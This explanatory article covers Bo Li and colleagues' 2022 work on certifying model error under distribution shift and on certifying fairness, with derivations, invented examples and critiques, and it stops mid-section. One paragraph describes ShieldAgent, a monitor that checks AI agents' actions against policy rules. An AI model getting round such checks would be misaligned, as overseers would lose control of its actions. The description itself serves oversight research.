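# Bo Li's work on certifying fairness and out-of-distribution generalization

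## What does it mean to certify a model against a change in its data?

Bo Li is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who works on trustworthy machine learning, the study of how models fail and what can be proved about their failures. In 2022 she co-authored two papers on a common kind of failure, in which a model does well on test data from the same source as its training data but does poorly when used on data that differ. Researchers call this difference in the data a distribution shift. Both papers show how to compute a certificate, which is a bound on the model's loss (a score of how wrong its predictions are) with a proof that the bound holds for every shift that meets stated conditions.

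*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber et al., 2022) bounds the error of any model using only its outputs. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang et al., 2022) bounds a model's loss on populations in which every group has the same rate of each outcome. Maurice Weber of ETH Zurich is first author of the first paper, and Bo Li is fifth of six. Mintong Kang and Linyi Li contributed equally to the second, where Bo Li is last author. Linyi Li, whose doctoral thesis Bo Li advised with Tao Xie, is one of four people who worked on both papers. "Bo Li's work" here therefore means her share in a joint project between Illinois and Zurich.

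Li took her doctorate at Vanderbilt in 2016 and joined the Illinois faculty in 2018, according to UChicago's *Bo Li*, which also lists a research post in Chicago. The University of Illinois' *Bo Li* page lists her as an associate professor in its Siebel School of Computing and Data Science. She also co-founded Virtue AI, a security start-up. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Meta hired her and two of her co-founders in June 2026. By October, Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. Gold's *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026) reported that the company blamed clashing work styles.

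### One input, or a whole population

Certified methods, as Linyi Li (2025), in *Certified Trustworthiness in the Era of Large Language Models*, describes them, provide computable guarantees about the worst case under certain conditions. The older kind concerns a single input. Take a photograph of a stop sign that a model classifies correctly. An attacker can sometimes change the pixels so slightly that no person would notice, and the model's answer flips. A per-input certificate rules this out within a set limit. If x is the photograph and h(x) the model's answer, the certificate is a proof that

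h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖x′ − x‖ measures the size of the change, for instance as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. One widely used method has the model classify many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and takes the majority answer. A small change to the picture barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large enough majority.

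Suppose a model reads scans and classifies patients as ill or healthy. At the clinic that supplied the data, half the patients are ill, and the model is wrong on 2% of the healthy and 20% of the ill, for an overall error of 11%. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common.) The model then moves to a specialist hospital where 70% of patients are ill, and its error rises to 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20%, or 14.6%. Nobody has tampered with the scans, and the model treats each patient as before. A per-input certificate for every scan in the old clinic would not have given any warning, because only the proportion of ill patients changed.

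Weber and colleagues make the same distinction. Certified adversarial robustness concerns single instances, whereas they aim to bound the risk over a set of distributions. But a distribution-level certificate bounds an average, so it guarantees nothing about any particular patient, and a model can satisfy it while being consistently wrong about the same few people.

### Worst-case risk

Some notation makes the second kind of certificate exact. P is the distribution the available data come from, meaning the probability of every possible case, where a case is an input x together with its true label y. Q is the shifted distribution the model may meet. The loss ℓ scores each prediction; with the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the average loss is simply the error rate. Write E_Q[ℓ] for the expected loss when cases come from Q. The worst-case risk is then

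R(ρ) = the largest value of E_Q[ℓ] over all Q whose distance from P is at most ρ.

A certificate is any computable number that is provably at least R(ρ). It is tight if some permitted Q reaches it, and vacuous if it rules nothing out, such as an upper bound of 100% on the error rate. Weber and colleagues trace this approach to Scarf's 1958 study of inventory management. In that setting, a shopkeeper who does not know next season's demand can still plan for the worst plausible demand.

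Two kinds of shift recur in this literature. In a label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the cases within each label stay as they were. The move to the specialist hospital is a label shift because more of the patients are ill, but the ill patients are of the same sort. In a covariate shift, the input features (covariates) change while the relation from input to label stays fixed. Weber and colleagues give the example of a wildlife camera or self-driving car going from day to night. They loosely describe covariate shift as keeping label frequencies constant, but their formula does not require that. For example, if older patients are ill more often and the hospital starts to see more of them, the share of ill patients also rises.

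Many real shifts are neither. If doctors revise the definition of the disease, the same scan gets a different label, so the relation between scan and label, which a covariate shift holds fixed, changes.

### How far apart are two distributions?

Everything now depends on the distance. Both 2022 papers use the Hellinger distance. If p(z) and q(z) are the probabilities that P and Q give to a case z, then

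H(P, Q) = √( ½ · Σ (√p(z) − √q(z))² ),

with the sum running over all cases, or an integral in its place when the cases form a continuum. The distance is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they share no possible outcomes.

For a pure label shift the formula needs only the label frequencies. Going from 50/50 to 70/30, the square roots go from 0.707 and 0.707 to 0.837 and 0.548. The squared differences sum to 0.042; half of that is 0.021, and its square root is about 0.145. For the imaginary clinic the scale looks like this:

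| Share of patients who are ill | Hellinger distance from the 50/50 clinic | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 11.0% |
| 60% | 0.07 | 12.8% |
| 70% | 0.15 | 14.6% |
| 90% | 0.32 | 18.2% |
| 100% | 0.54 | 20.0% |

So a radius that sounds small can represent a large change. A hospital where every patient is sick is only about halfway along the scale, because sick patients already made up half of the old clinic's cases. The distance is also more sensitive to changes in rare outcomes than in common ones. Raising the frequency of a disease from 1% to 5% gives a distance of about 0.09, while raising it from 50% to 54% gives about 0.03.

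The total variation distance, a more familiar measure, is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. Kang and colleagues note that it is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance. At a radius of 0.145, then, no event's probability can rise by more than about 20.5 percentage points. The change from 50% to 70% ill, a rise of 20 points, is close to that limit.

A model's mistake is also an event, and its worst-case probability depends on which kinds of shift can occur. If only label shifts can occur, the true worst case for the clinic at radius 0.145 is 14.6%. If any shift of that size can occur, Q may also put more probability on the scans the model misreads, and the formula of Weber and colleagues then gives a worst case of about 27%. They acknowledge that a certificate for the whole ball of radius ρ also covers shifts the user is not worried about, so it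 is more pessimistic than someone who fears only a label shift would want.

### The Wasserstein certificate and its limits

In 2022, Weber and colleagues set out to improve on an existing certificate for whole distributions, which Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi introduced in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017). The certificate uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution, P, into another, Q. The definition starts with a cost c(z, z₀) for moving a case from z₀ to z, such as the squared distance between two images, with an infinite cost for changing the label. The distance is the lowest average cost of any plan that turns P into Q.

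If every scan is brightened by one shade of grey, the Wasserstein distance is tiny because each picture has changed only slightly. The Hellinger distance, however, may be 1, because P may never produce the brightened pictures. Like a per-input certificate, the certificate of Sinha and colleagues lets an adversary change individual inputs, but it limits the average change rather than each one.

Call that limit r. The method puts a price γ on each unit of movement and asks, for each case z₀, how much loss an adversary could cause net of the price:

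φ(z₀) = the largest value of ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z₀) over all z.

By this definition, a case that moves from z₀ to z has a loss of at most φ(z₀) + γ·c(z, z₀). Averaging over any plan whose average cost is at most r gives

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[φ] + γr,

and that is the certificate, apart from an added allowance for having only a finite sample from P. Sinha and colleagues also proved that, with the best choice of γ, the inequality becomes an equality for the worst Q. As mathematics it is hard to improve on.

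Computing φ is difficult because it requires finding the largest value of ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z₀). A search that stops at a lower peak returns too small a number, which can't be trusted as an upper bound. Sinha and colleagues address this by assuming the loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. When γ is larger than L, the penalty γ·c(z, z₀) curves upward faster than the loss can, so the difference between them has a single peak, and simple hill-climbing finds it.

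Many standard networks do not meet this smoothness condition because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The kink at zero means that no finite L exists. Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. They recommended smooth units, such as the exponential linear unit (ELU). The 0–1 loss is also excluded because it jumps at the boundary between two answers, so a user who wants a guarantee about the error rate has to accept one about a smooth substitute.

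Even for smooth networks, the certificate weakens as the network grows, because larger networks tend to have larger values of L and looser estimates of them. The method requires γ to be at least L, so the term γr is at least Lr. If the loss never exceeds 1 and the best available estimate of L is 1,000, the certificate is vacuous once r reaches 0.001.

The experiments were accordingly small. One used artificial points in the plane and a network with hidden layers of four and two units. Another used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a network with three convolutional layers and ELU units. On MNIST, the computed certificate stayed above the worst loss that Sinha and colleagues could find on the test data, and it nearly matched that loss around the level of robustness the model had reached in training. However, the plotted certificates leave out the finite-sample allowance,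 and at the chosen penalty the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training images. The allowance grows with the richness of the class of models, and Sinha and colleagues wrote that the full bounds "may be too large" for practical use where security is critical.

When Weber and colleagues surveyed the available certificates five years later, the largest dataset they listed for any earlier method was still MNIST. Their own method replaces the smoothness requirement with a much weaker one, that the loss has a known maximum.

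### Naming the threat first

In an interview in *Taking the Time to Implement Trust in AI* (Seidlitz, 2023), Li called it "almost impossible" to say that a system is trustworthy against any arbitrary attack. In her account, the threat model (a statement of what an adversary can do) and the requirements therefore need to be precise and come first. Only then can a system offer guarantees "for the metrics you care about".

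In the 2022 papers, the radius ρ serves as the threat model. The maximum is taken over every distribution Q within ρ of P, as if an adversary could choose any of them, though no adversary need exist. Whoever asks for a certificate must also choose the loss, which is the metric in Li's sense. For the clinic, a radius of 0.15 covers the hospital where 70% of patients are ill but not the one where 90% are. It also covers a hospital where up to about 4% of the cases are of a kind the clinic never saw. A radius of 0.32 raises that limit to close to 20%.

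Later in the same interview, Li made a remark that seems to conflict with this statement. Speaking of a cybersecurity institute she had joined, she said that its guarantees "will hold against unforeseen attacks, as well." The two statements are consistent if "unforeseen" means an attack that nobody had listed but that still falls within the stated limits. A certificate with a radius covers such cases because it holds for every Q in the ball, including those no one has thought to test. It guarantees nothing against attacks outside the limits, and if Li meant those too, her claim goes well beyond anything in the 2022 papers.

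Li's more recent work specifies the threat with a policy document instead of a radius. In her talk *Guarding the Age of Agents*, she presented ShieldAgent, a program that supervises AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as operating websites. ShieldAgent extracts safety rules from written policy documents, encodes them in a probabilistic model, and checks an agent's sequence of actions against the rules that apply. It checks one sequence at a time, so it is closer to the stop sign example than to the clinic example. For evaluation, Li's abstract offers a benchmark of 3,000 instruction–action pairs but no bound on how often a violation would get through.

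## How can error be bounded for a model whose internals are unknown?

Weber and colleagues run the model on labelled test cases and use the recorded losses to compute an upper limit on the average loss under every distribution Q within distance ρ of P. They don't need to know anything about the network's layers or weights. Their argument represents each distribution as a vector of length one, so that the distance between two distributions becomes an angle. Limiting that angle limits how much the average loss can rise.

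The idea comes from quantum chemistry, where a molecule's state is also a unit vector and a quantity such as its energy is an average computed from that vector. In 1968 Weinhold showed how to bound such an average when a chemist has only an approximation to the true state. In *Toward Reliability in the NISQ Era* (2021), Weber, Anand and colleagues, including Bo Li, extended the method to noisy quantum computers to bound how far a noisy result can lie from the ideal one. The paper's lower bound has the same algebraic form as the one derived below.

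### Turning probabilities into angles

Suppose the list of possible cases is finite. (For a continuum, integrals replace the sums.) Write down √p(z) for every case z, and call the resulting vector ψ_P. Its squared length is the sum of all the p(z), which is 1. Do the same for Q. The inner product ⟨ψ_P, ψ_Q⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and expanding the square in the definition of the Hellinger distance gives

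⟨ψ_P, ψ_Q⟩ = Σ √(p(z)·q(z)) = 1 − H(P, Q)².

The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. A radius of ρ therefore allows any angle up to θ, where cos θ = 1 − ρ². The maximum angle θ is about 8 degrees for ρ = 0.1 and 90 degrees for ρ = 1.

Averages can also be written as inner products. Let M be the largest possible loss, so that f = M − ℓ is never negative. Multiplying each entry of ψ_P by f(z) gives a third vector, fψ_P, and ⟨ψ_P, fψ_P⟩ is the average of f under P. If the loss has mean μ and standard deviation σ under P, then f has mean m = M − μ and the same standard deviation. The remaining inner product, x = ⟨ψ_Q, fψ_P⟩, is unknown because it involves Q.

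The Gram matrix of the three vectors is the 3 × 3 table of all their inner products. Its determinant is the square of the volume of the box that the vectors span, so it cannot be negative. For a Q at angle θ from P, multiplying it out gives

σ²·sin²θ − (x − m·cos θ)² ≥ 0,

and therefore x ≥ m·cos θ − σ·sin θ.

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Splitting f into √f·√f and giving one factor to each vector yields x ≤ √(E_Q[f])·√m. The two inequalities for x combine into

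E_Q[f] ≥ (m·cos θ − σ·sin θ)² / m,

as long as the expression in brackets is not negative. Since f = M − ℓ, a lower limit on f is an upper limit on the loss. The limit on the loss rises with the angle, so the value at the edge of the ball also covers every Q inside it.

### What the theorem needs

Expanding the square gives the main result of Weber and colleagues, their Theorem 2.2. For every Q within ρ of P,

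E_Q[ℓ] ≤ μ + 2σ·sin θ·cos θ + sin²θ·[M − μ − σ²/(M − μ)],

with cos θ = 1 − ρ² and sin²θ = ρ²(2 − ρ²). The formula needs only the mean, the standard deviation and the maximum of the loss. The radius must satisfy

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/√(1 + (M − μ)²/σ²),

which is the condition that the expression in brackets above is not negative. At that limit the bound equals M, so a larger radius leaves only the trivial statement that no loss exceeds the maximum.

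At small enough radii, the term with σ is the larger of the two added to μ. For a loss between 0 and 1 that averages 0.1, and a radius of 0.1, the bound is 0.200 if the standard deviation is 0.3 and 0.132 if it is 0.05. When all the known cases have nearly the same loss, making some of them more frequent hardly changes the average. Most of the remaining increase comes from the third term, which accounts for the possibility that Q gives about 2% of its probability to new cases with the maximum loss.

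The theorem assumes little about the model, so it is easy to reuse. *C-RAG* (2024) restates it as a lemma and uses it to bound the risk of a bad answer when the data shift, for language models that look up documents before they answer.

### The error rate

With the 0–1 loss, M is 1, the mean is the error rate e, and the variance is e(1 − e). Weber and colleagues give the bound for this case as

e + 2·sin θ·cos θ·√(e(1 − e)) + sin²θ·(1 − 2e),

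valid for ρ² ≤ 1 − √e. For a 10% error rate and a radius of 0.1, the three terms are 10.0, 8.4 and 1.6 percentage points, for a total of 20.0%. Some other values:

| Error rate under P | Bound at ρ = 0.1 | Bound at ρ = 0.2 | Bound at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 53.7% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 32.4% | 74.8% |
| 25% | 38.1% | 52.2% | 89.8% |

The more accurate a model is, the larger its worst-case error is relative to its test error. At radius 0.1, a model with 1% test error has a worst-case error of nearly 6%.

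Are these numbers too pessimistic? For the error rate they are not, as a short derivation shows. Choose the angle α for which e = sin²α. The three terms then collapse, by the addition formula for sines, into

worst-case error ≤ sin²(α + θ).

Now build a Q by changing only two things: the total probability of the cases the model gets wrong becomes sin²(α + θ), and the total for the cases it gets right becomes cos²(α + θ). Within each group, the relative frequencies stay as they were. The inner product of ψ_P and ψ_Q is then

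sin α·sin(α + θ) + cos α·cos(α + θ) = cos θ,

so this Q lies exactly at distance ρ, and its error rate equals the bound. The certificate is therefore tight for the 0–1 loss whenever the model makes some errors under P. If it makes none, Q has to draw its errors from cases that P never produces.

Weber and colleagues do not prove that the bound is tight for losses in general, and for most losses it is not. A distribution Q can reach the bound only if both inequalities in the proof hold with equality. For a positive radius, this requires a loss that takes just two values, one of which is M. The certificate is still valid for graded losses, but no Q reaches it.

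Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues had found a similar reduction to two outcomes in *Robust Validation* (2020). They wanted prediction sets, which are sets of answers that contain the right one with a stated probability, to stay reliable under any shift of limited size. The worst case was again a movement of probability between two groups of cases. Their result does not cover the Hellinger distance, because it assumes a measure of shift that rules out cases P never produces.

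### From a test set to a certificate

In practice nobody knows μ and σ exactly, so Weber and colleagues compute upper limits for them that hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the test set, and put those limits into the theorem. With n test cases, the margin is M·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for the mean and M·√(2·ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)) for the standard deviation. The test set itself cannot serve as P because a finite list of cases is at Hellinger distance 1 from any continuous distribution, so a ball of smaller radius around it would contain none of the distributions of interest.

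At 99% confidence, the margin on an error rate is about 0.7 percentage points with 50,000 cases, the size of ImageNet's standard validation set, and 3.6 points with 2,000. The margin on the standard deviation is about twice as large. With these margins, a model with an observed error of 10% has a certified error bound of 21.1% at radius 0.1 with 50,000 cases and 25.5% with 2,000, compared with 20.0% if the true error were known. Weber and colleagues note that sharper inequalities could reduce the margins. For the error rate, the variance follows from the mean, so an exact binomial limit on the error would be enough to lower the 25.5% bound to about 22%.

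The printed formula in their Corollary 3.1 seems to omit the margin for sampling error in the mean. When ρ = 0, Q must equal P and the formula reduces to the observed average, but the true average is higher than that about half the time. The procedure in their appendix is correct, and the figures above follow it. If the published curves follow the printed formula, those based on 2,000 cases are 3.6 points too low.

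### The experiments

Weber and colleagues computed certificates for four large models: EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), BERT on Yelp reviews (2,000 test examples), and DeBERTa on SNLI (sentence pairs, with 10,000 test examples). For each model they bounded the error rate and the Jensen–Shannon loss, which falls from 1 to 0 as the model gives more probability to the correct label. They report that their ImageNet certificates are the first non-vacuous ones of this kind for that dataset.

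That extends the reach of certification, but the calculation doesn't depend on the network's size. A small model with the same error rate on the same number of test cases would get the same certificate. Certificates for the error rate also rank models in the same order as their test accuracy, so they cannot show that one of two equally accurate models is more fragile.

They also certified the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. They trained one network to tell water ouzels from stoves and another to tell birds from horses. AUC is an average over pairs, so a lower-bound version of the theorem applies once the shift in the pairs is bounded. If the positives and the negatives each shift by at most ρ, the pairs shift by at most √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)), or 0.141 for ρ = 0.1. At that ρ, an AUC of 0.95 would stay at or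 above 0.83, before allowing for sampling error. This bound is cautious, because it may be impossible to produce the worst reweighting of pairs by shifting the positives and the negatives separately.

#### Label shifts

To compare the certificates with actual losses, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 shifted class distributions on CIFAR-10 and Yelp. They made some classes rarer, removed others and added classes the model had never seen. Every error rate lay between the upper and lower certificates, with a clear gap. They suggest the gap exists because random shifts are seldom the worst case and because the certificate, as in the clinic example, also covers shifts that are not label shifts.

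The second effect can be large. If a model is wrong on 5% of each of ten equally common classes, removing one class gives a Hellinger distance of 0.23 and leaves the error at 5%, as would any other change in the mix of these classes. The certified upper bound on error at that distance is 27%. Adding an unseen class that makes up 10% of the data gives the same distance, and the error rises to 14.5% if the model gets all the new cases wrong. Someone concerned only about changes in the mix of known classes would do better to measure the error on each class and find the worst mix directly. In their slides, Weber and colleagues list tighter certificates for specific shifts as future work.

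#### Colored MNIST

The certificates matched the measured loss most closely on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with colour added. In the training data the digits 0–4 are green and 5–9 are red, and in the test data the colours are swapped. A classifier trained to sort the digits into these two groups learns to use colour, which works perfectly on the training data and fails on the test data. Weber and colleagues mixed the two sets, with a share γ from the training distribution, and found their certificates "quite tight".

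The design of the experiment forces the two curves to coincide, apart from the sampling margin. A classifier that relies entirely on colour has an error rate of 1 − γ on the mixture. The Hellinger distance from the training distribution to the mixture is √(1 − √γ), and at that distance the theorem's bound for a model with no errors under P is also exactly 1 − γ.

A classifier that does worse on shifted data can still get a better certificate. Suppose a second model classifies the digits by shape and is wrong on 1% of them whatever their colour. On an even mixture, its error is still 1%, while the colour classifier's is 50%. But the certificate at that distance is 60% for the shape classifier and 50% for the colour classifier, because the colour classifier did slightly better on the original data.

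### Is it better than a Wasserstein certificate?

The abstract says that the method "performs considerably better" than the state of the art on smaller tasks. The evidence comes from artificial data: two round clouds of points in the plane, one for each class, centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The shift moves every point by the same vector δ. For this family of shifts the two distances convert exactly:

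Wasserstein distance = ‖δ‖, and Hellinger distance = √(1 − exp(−‖δ‖²/8)).

A move of 0.5 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.18, and a move of 1 gives 0.34. Weber and colleagues bounded the Jensen–Shannon loss of small ELU networks of various widths and depths with their own Hellinger certificate and two Wasserstein certificates, one by Sinha and colleagues and one by Cranko and colleagues that uses the model's steepest slope. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous as the move grew. Both Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks got larger, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

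The comparison is fair for someone concerned with exactly this kind of move on exactly these data. It does not carry over to other data, because the conversion between Wasserstein and Hellinger distance depends on how spread out the points are. If the clouds had a standard deviation of 0.1, a move of 0.5 would still be a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, but the Hellinger distance would be 0.98, and the certificate would be vacuous for any model with more than about 0.2% error.

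The two balls also contain different distributions. A tiny change to every case, like the brightening of the scans, can give a Hellinger distance of 1. Replacing 1% of the cases with points from a very distant source gives a Hellinger distance of only 0.07, but the Wasserstein distance grows without limit as the source moves away. The review *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* collects inequalities between ten such measures. When no two points are more than D apart, the Wasserstein distance is at most √2·D times the Hellinger distance, but without further assumptions the Wasserstein distance gives no bound on the Hellinger distance. A lower number from one method is therefore a better result only when both are applied to the same family of shifts, such as the moving clouds.

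A later test on shifted data was less favorable to the Hellinger bound. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, to forecast a building's electricity use for the next 24 hours from the previous 96. They added disturbances to the readings and compared the Hellinger bound with their own, which was much tighter. The Hellinger bound became unusable once the disturbance passed about 0.35 kilowatts. But their bound is designed for added disturbances and requires access to the network's internal states. They also used squared error, which lacks the natural maximum that the theorem of Weber and colleagues requires, and they had to approximate the data's distribution to compute a Hellinger distance.

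Wasserstein certificates have also improved since 2022. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) removed the smoothness requirement. For each distance t, the method finds the largest rise in loss that moving any test case by t can cause, then draws the lowest concave curve that stays on or above those values. The curve's height at the permitted Wasserstein distance bounds the increase in average loss, even if the loss function is discontinuous. For the error rate, though, a single correctly classified case near the decision boundary makes the curve climb steeply. If the nearest such case is t₀ from the boundary, the bound on the increase reaches 100 percentage points at a Wasserstein distance of t₀. The practical version for neural networks analyzes them layer by layer, so it can't be used when a user can see only the model's outputs.

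## How can fairness be certified on a population the model has not met?

Kang and colleagues keep the ball of radius ρ around P but count only the distributions in it that they call fair. Their certificate is an upper bound on

the largest value of E_Q[ℓ] over all fair distributions Q with H(P, Q) ≤ ρ.

A sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, defines the groups. A group's base rate for a label is the share of its members who truly have that label. A distribution is fair if each label has the same base rate in every group. Fairness in this sense is a property of the population and does not depend on a model's predictions. For example, a population is not fair if 20% of one group and 60% of another have a condition.

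Kang and colleagues argue that the way people collect training data often skews it, and that a test set with the same skew can hide a model's bias. They therefore ask how the model would perform on a population without the skew, and treat its loss there as a sign of its "intrinsic fairness".

### Why equal base rates?

Two common definitions of a fair model conflict when base rates differ. Demographic parity, as Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define it, requires a model to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Equalized odds requires the true positive rate t (the share of real positives that the model labels positive) and the false positive rate f (the share of real negatives that it labels positive) to be the same in every group. In a group with base rate b, the overall rate of positive predictions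 is

b·t + (1 − b)·f = f + b·(t − f).

If two groups share t and f but differ in b, their rates of positive prediction also differ, unless t = f, which makes the predictions independent of the truth. Even a perfect model, with t = 1 and f = 0, gives positive predictions to 20% of one group and 60% of the other, matching their base rates. When base rates are equal, a perfect model satisfies both definitions. Kang and colleagues therefore describe their certificate as the gap to a perfectly fair model in a setting where one could exist.

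They also point out that if cases with a given label look alike across groups, equal base rates make the groups' data identical. Looking alike across groups is a strong assumption, which fails when, for example, ill patients in one group have different symptoms from those in another.

### Splitting the population

The fairness condition is awkward to impose on a whole distribution. Kang and colleagues get around this by splitting the population into subpopulations, each containing all the cases with one value s of the sensitive attribute and one true label y. Let p_{s,y} and q_{s,y} be the subpopulation's share of P and of Q, and let H_{s,y} be the Hellinger distance between its cases under P and its cases under Q. No case belongs to two subpopulations, so the sum Σ √(p(z)·q(z)), which equals 1 − H(P, Q)², breaks into one piece for each. The distance condition H(P, Q) ≤ ρ then becomes

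Σ √(p_{s,y}·q_{s,y})·(1 − H_{s,y}²) ≥ 1 − ρ².

Fairness is now easy to express. Equal base rates mean that group and label are statistically independent, so each share is a product,

q_{s,y} = k_s·r_y,

where k_s is the size of group s and r_y is the overall frequency of label y. Any sizes and frequencies that each add up to 1 give a fair distribution, and every fair distribution has this form.

### When only the sizes change

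In sensitive shifting, the subpopulations may grow or shrink but the cases inside them stay the same. Every H_{s,y} is then 0, and the model's average loss E_{s,y} in each subpopulation is the same under Q as under P. Theorem 2 of Kang and colleagues gives the certificate as the largest value of

Σ k_s·r_y·E_{s,y}, subject to Σ √(p_{s,y}·k_s·r_y) ≥ 1 − ρ².

This certificate is tight, because any k and r that meet the condition describe a permitted Q.

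Take an invented population with two groups, A and B, and a model whose average error is 12.5%:

| | Error rate | Share of P | Share of nearest fair Q | Share of worst fair Q at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, label 0 | 5% | 40% | 30.5% | 25.0% |
| A, label 1 | 40% | 10% | 19.5% | 31.3% |
| B, label 0 | 10% | 20% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| B, label 1 | 15% | 30% | 19.5% | 24.3% |
| **Average error** | | 12.5% | 15.3% | 19.4% |
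| **Error in A / in B** | | 12.0% / 13.0% | 18.7% / 12.0% | 24.5% / 12.8% |

On the original data, the model seems to treat the groups about equally. It is bad at recognizing positives in group A, but A has few of them. Once the base rates are equal, A's error is clearly higher than B's. Kang and colleagues want to expose this kind of hidden bias.

The nearest fair distribution lies at distance 0.149, so no smaller radius gives a certificate. In general, this minimum distance is √(1 − σ), where σ (here 0.978) is the largest singular value of the matrix with entries √p_{s,y}. Kang and colleagues suggest that when no fair distribution lies within the chosen radius, the model's fairness is generally low. But the minimum distance depends only on the data, so even a model that never makes a mistake would have no certificate below 0.149.

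#### Is the problem convex?

Kang and colleagues call the optimization in Theorem 2 convex, which would mean that any local maximum a solver finds is also global. The distance constraint is convex in k and r together. Their proof in Appendix C.3 treats the objective as linear, but the objective multiplies k by r, so it is linear in each only when the other is fixed.

The example shows the difference. If k is the size of group A and r the frequency of label 1, the average error is

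0.1 − 0.05k + 0.05r + 0.3kr.

This is 14.8% when k and r are both 0.4 and 20.8% when both are 0.6. When both are 0.5, it is 17.5%, less than the average of those two values (17.8%). This cannot happen in a convex maximization problem.

The theorem's maximum is still correct, but a standard solver may not find it. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of A's negatives and 40% of B's positives, and right on everyone else. At a very large radius, the error has one peak near 30%, where almost everyone is a negative from A, and another near 40%, where almost everyone is a positive from B. A solver that stopped at the lower peak would report an error bound that is too small. With two groups and two labels, this is easy to avoid because only two numbers are free, so a fine grid can cover their combinations. With many groups and labels, users would need a method that searches for the highest peak. The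 finite-sample version has a similar gap, since it also treats the shares p_{s,y} as unknown and its proof checks each kind of variable separately.

### When the cases change too

General shifting also lets the data inside each subpopulation change. Kang and colleagues apply the theorem of Weber and colleagues to each subpopulation separately, with H_{s,y} as the radius. They must then maximize the sum of these bounds, each weighted by k_s·r_y, over k, r and every H_{s,y}. That problem is not convex, but fixing k and r makes it convex in (1 − H_{s,y}²)². In Theorem 3, they therefore divide the range of each k and r into T small intervals and solve one convex problem for each combination. Within a combination, they round k and r in whichever direction raises the loss or loosens the distance condition, so the result may be too high but never too low. With two groups and two labels, about T²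 problems are enough, or 40,000 at the spacing of 0.005 that they used.

The theorem assumes that no subpopulation shifts so far that its own bound reaches M, the largest possible loss. Kang and colleagues defend this by noting that the limit on each subpopulation's shift is usually much larger than the overall radius ρ. This doesn't quite justify the assumption, because a subpopulation with 1% of the data can change completely when ρ is 0.1. However, the assumption is unnecessary, because the loss beyond the limit is still at most M, and the optimization can already reach M at the limit, using less of the permitted distance.

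Kang and colleagues do not claim that Theorem 3 is tight, because the theorem they borrow does not guarantee tightness. For the error rate, though, the borrowed bound is tight whenever the model makes some errors in the subpopulation, so the certificate approaches the true worst case as the grid gets finer. At radius 0.2, the worst case for the two groups above is about 31%. It would be 36% without the fairness condition, and it is 19.4% if only the group sizes can change.

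### The experiments

Kang and colleagues tested their certificates on six datasets that are standard in research on fairness:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | Sex |
| Compas | Whether a defendant will reoffend within two years | Race |
| Health | Ten-year mortality, from a patient's records and insurance claims | Age |
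| Lawschool | Whether a student passes the exam | Race |
| Crime | Whether a community has more violent crime than the median | Race |
| German | Whether a person is a good or bad credit risk | Sex |

In each case they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, using two groups and two labels. They then generated 30,000 fair distributions for each kind of shift and compared the model's loss on them with the certificate.

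For sensitive shifting, the certificate was close to the highest losses they found. This is a useful check on the computation, but the result was almost certain in advance, because the bound is proven to be tight and 30,000 random draws of two numbers will nearly always come close to the worst pair. For general shifting, they mixed the original cases with altered ones that P never produces. The certificates were still above all the measured losses, but by a wider margin.

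They also tried a non-skewness constraint, which limits how much the groups may differ in size. The constraint matters mostly at large radii, where the worst Q puts nearly everyone into the subpopulation that the model handles worst. In the invented example, requiring groups of equal size lowers the certificate only from 19.4% to 19.1% at radius 0.2, but from 40% to 27.5% at the largest radii.

#### The comparison with a Wasserstein bound

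No earlier certificate solved the same problem, so Kang and colleagues compared theirs with the Wasserstein certificate of Sinha and colleagues. They used two clouds of points like those of Weber and colleagues, but centred at (−2, −0.5) and (2, 0.5), and took the sign of the second coordinate as the sensitive attribute. Kang and colleagues' bound on the Jensen–Shannon loss was much lower than the Wasserstein certificate's.

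This is weak evidence that the method is better. The bound of Sinha and colleagues also covers unfair distributions, which is a harder problem. The conversion between the two distances is also exact only when Q is a shifted copy of the clouds, and no shifted copy is fair. However the clouds are shifted, the one with the higher centre has more of its points above zero, so label and group remain related. The conversion is therefore not exact for any distribution that both certificates cover.

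#### A biased model against an even one

To show that the certificate tracks fairness, Kang and colleagues compared their network for the Adult data with a hypothetical model that has the same overall error, 14.8%, in all four subpopulations. The last column below applies the formula of Weber and colleagues, which has no fairness condition, to an error rate of 14.8%:

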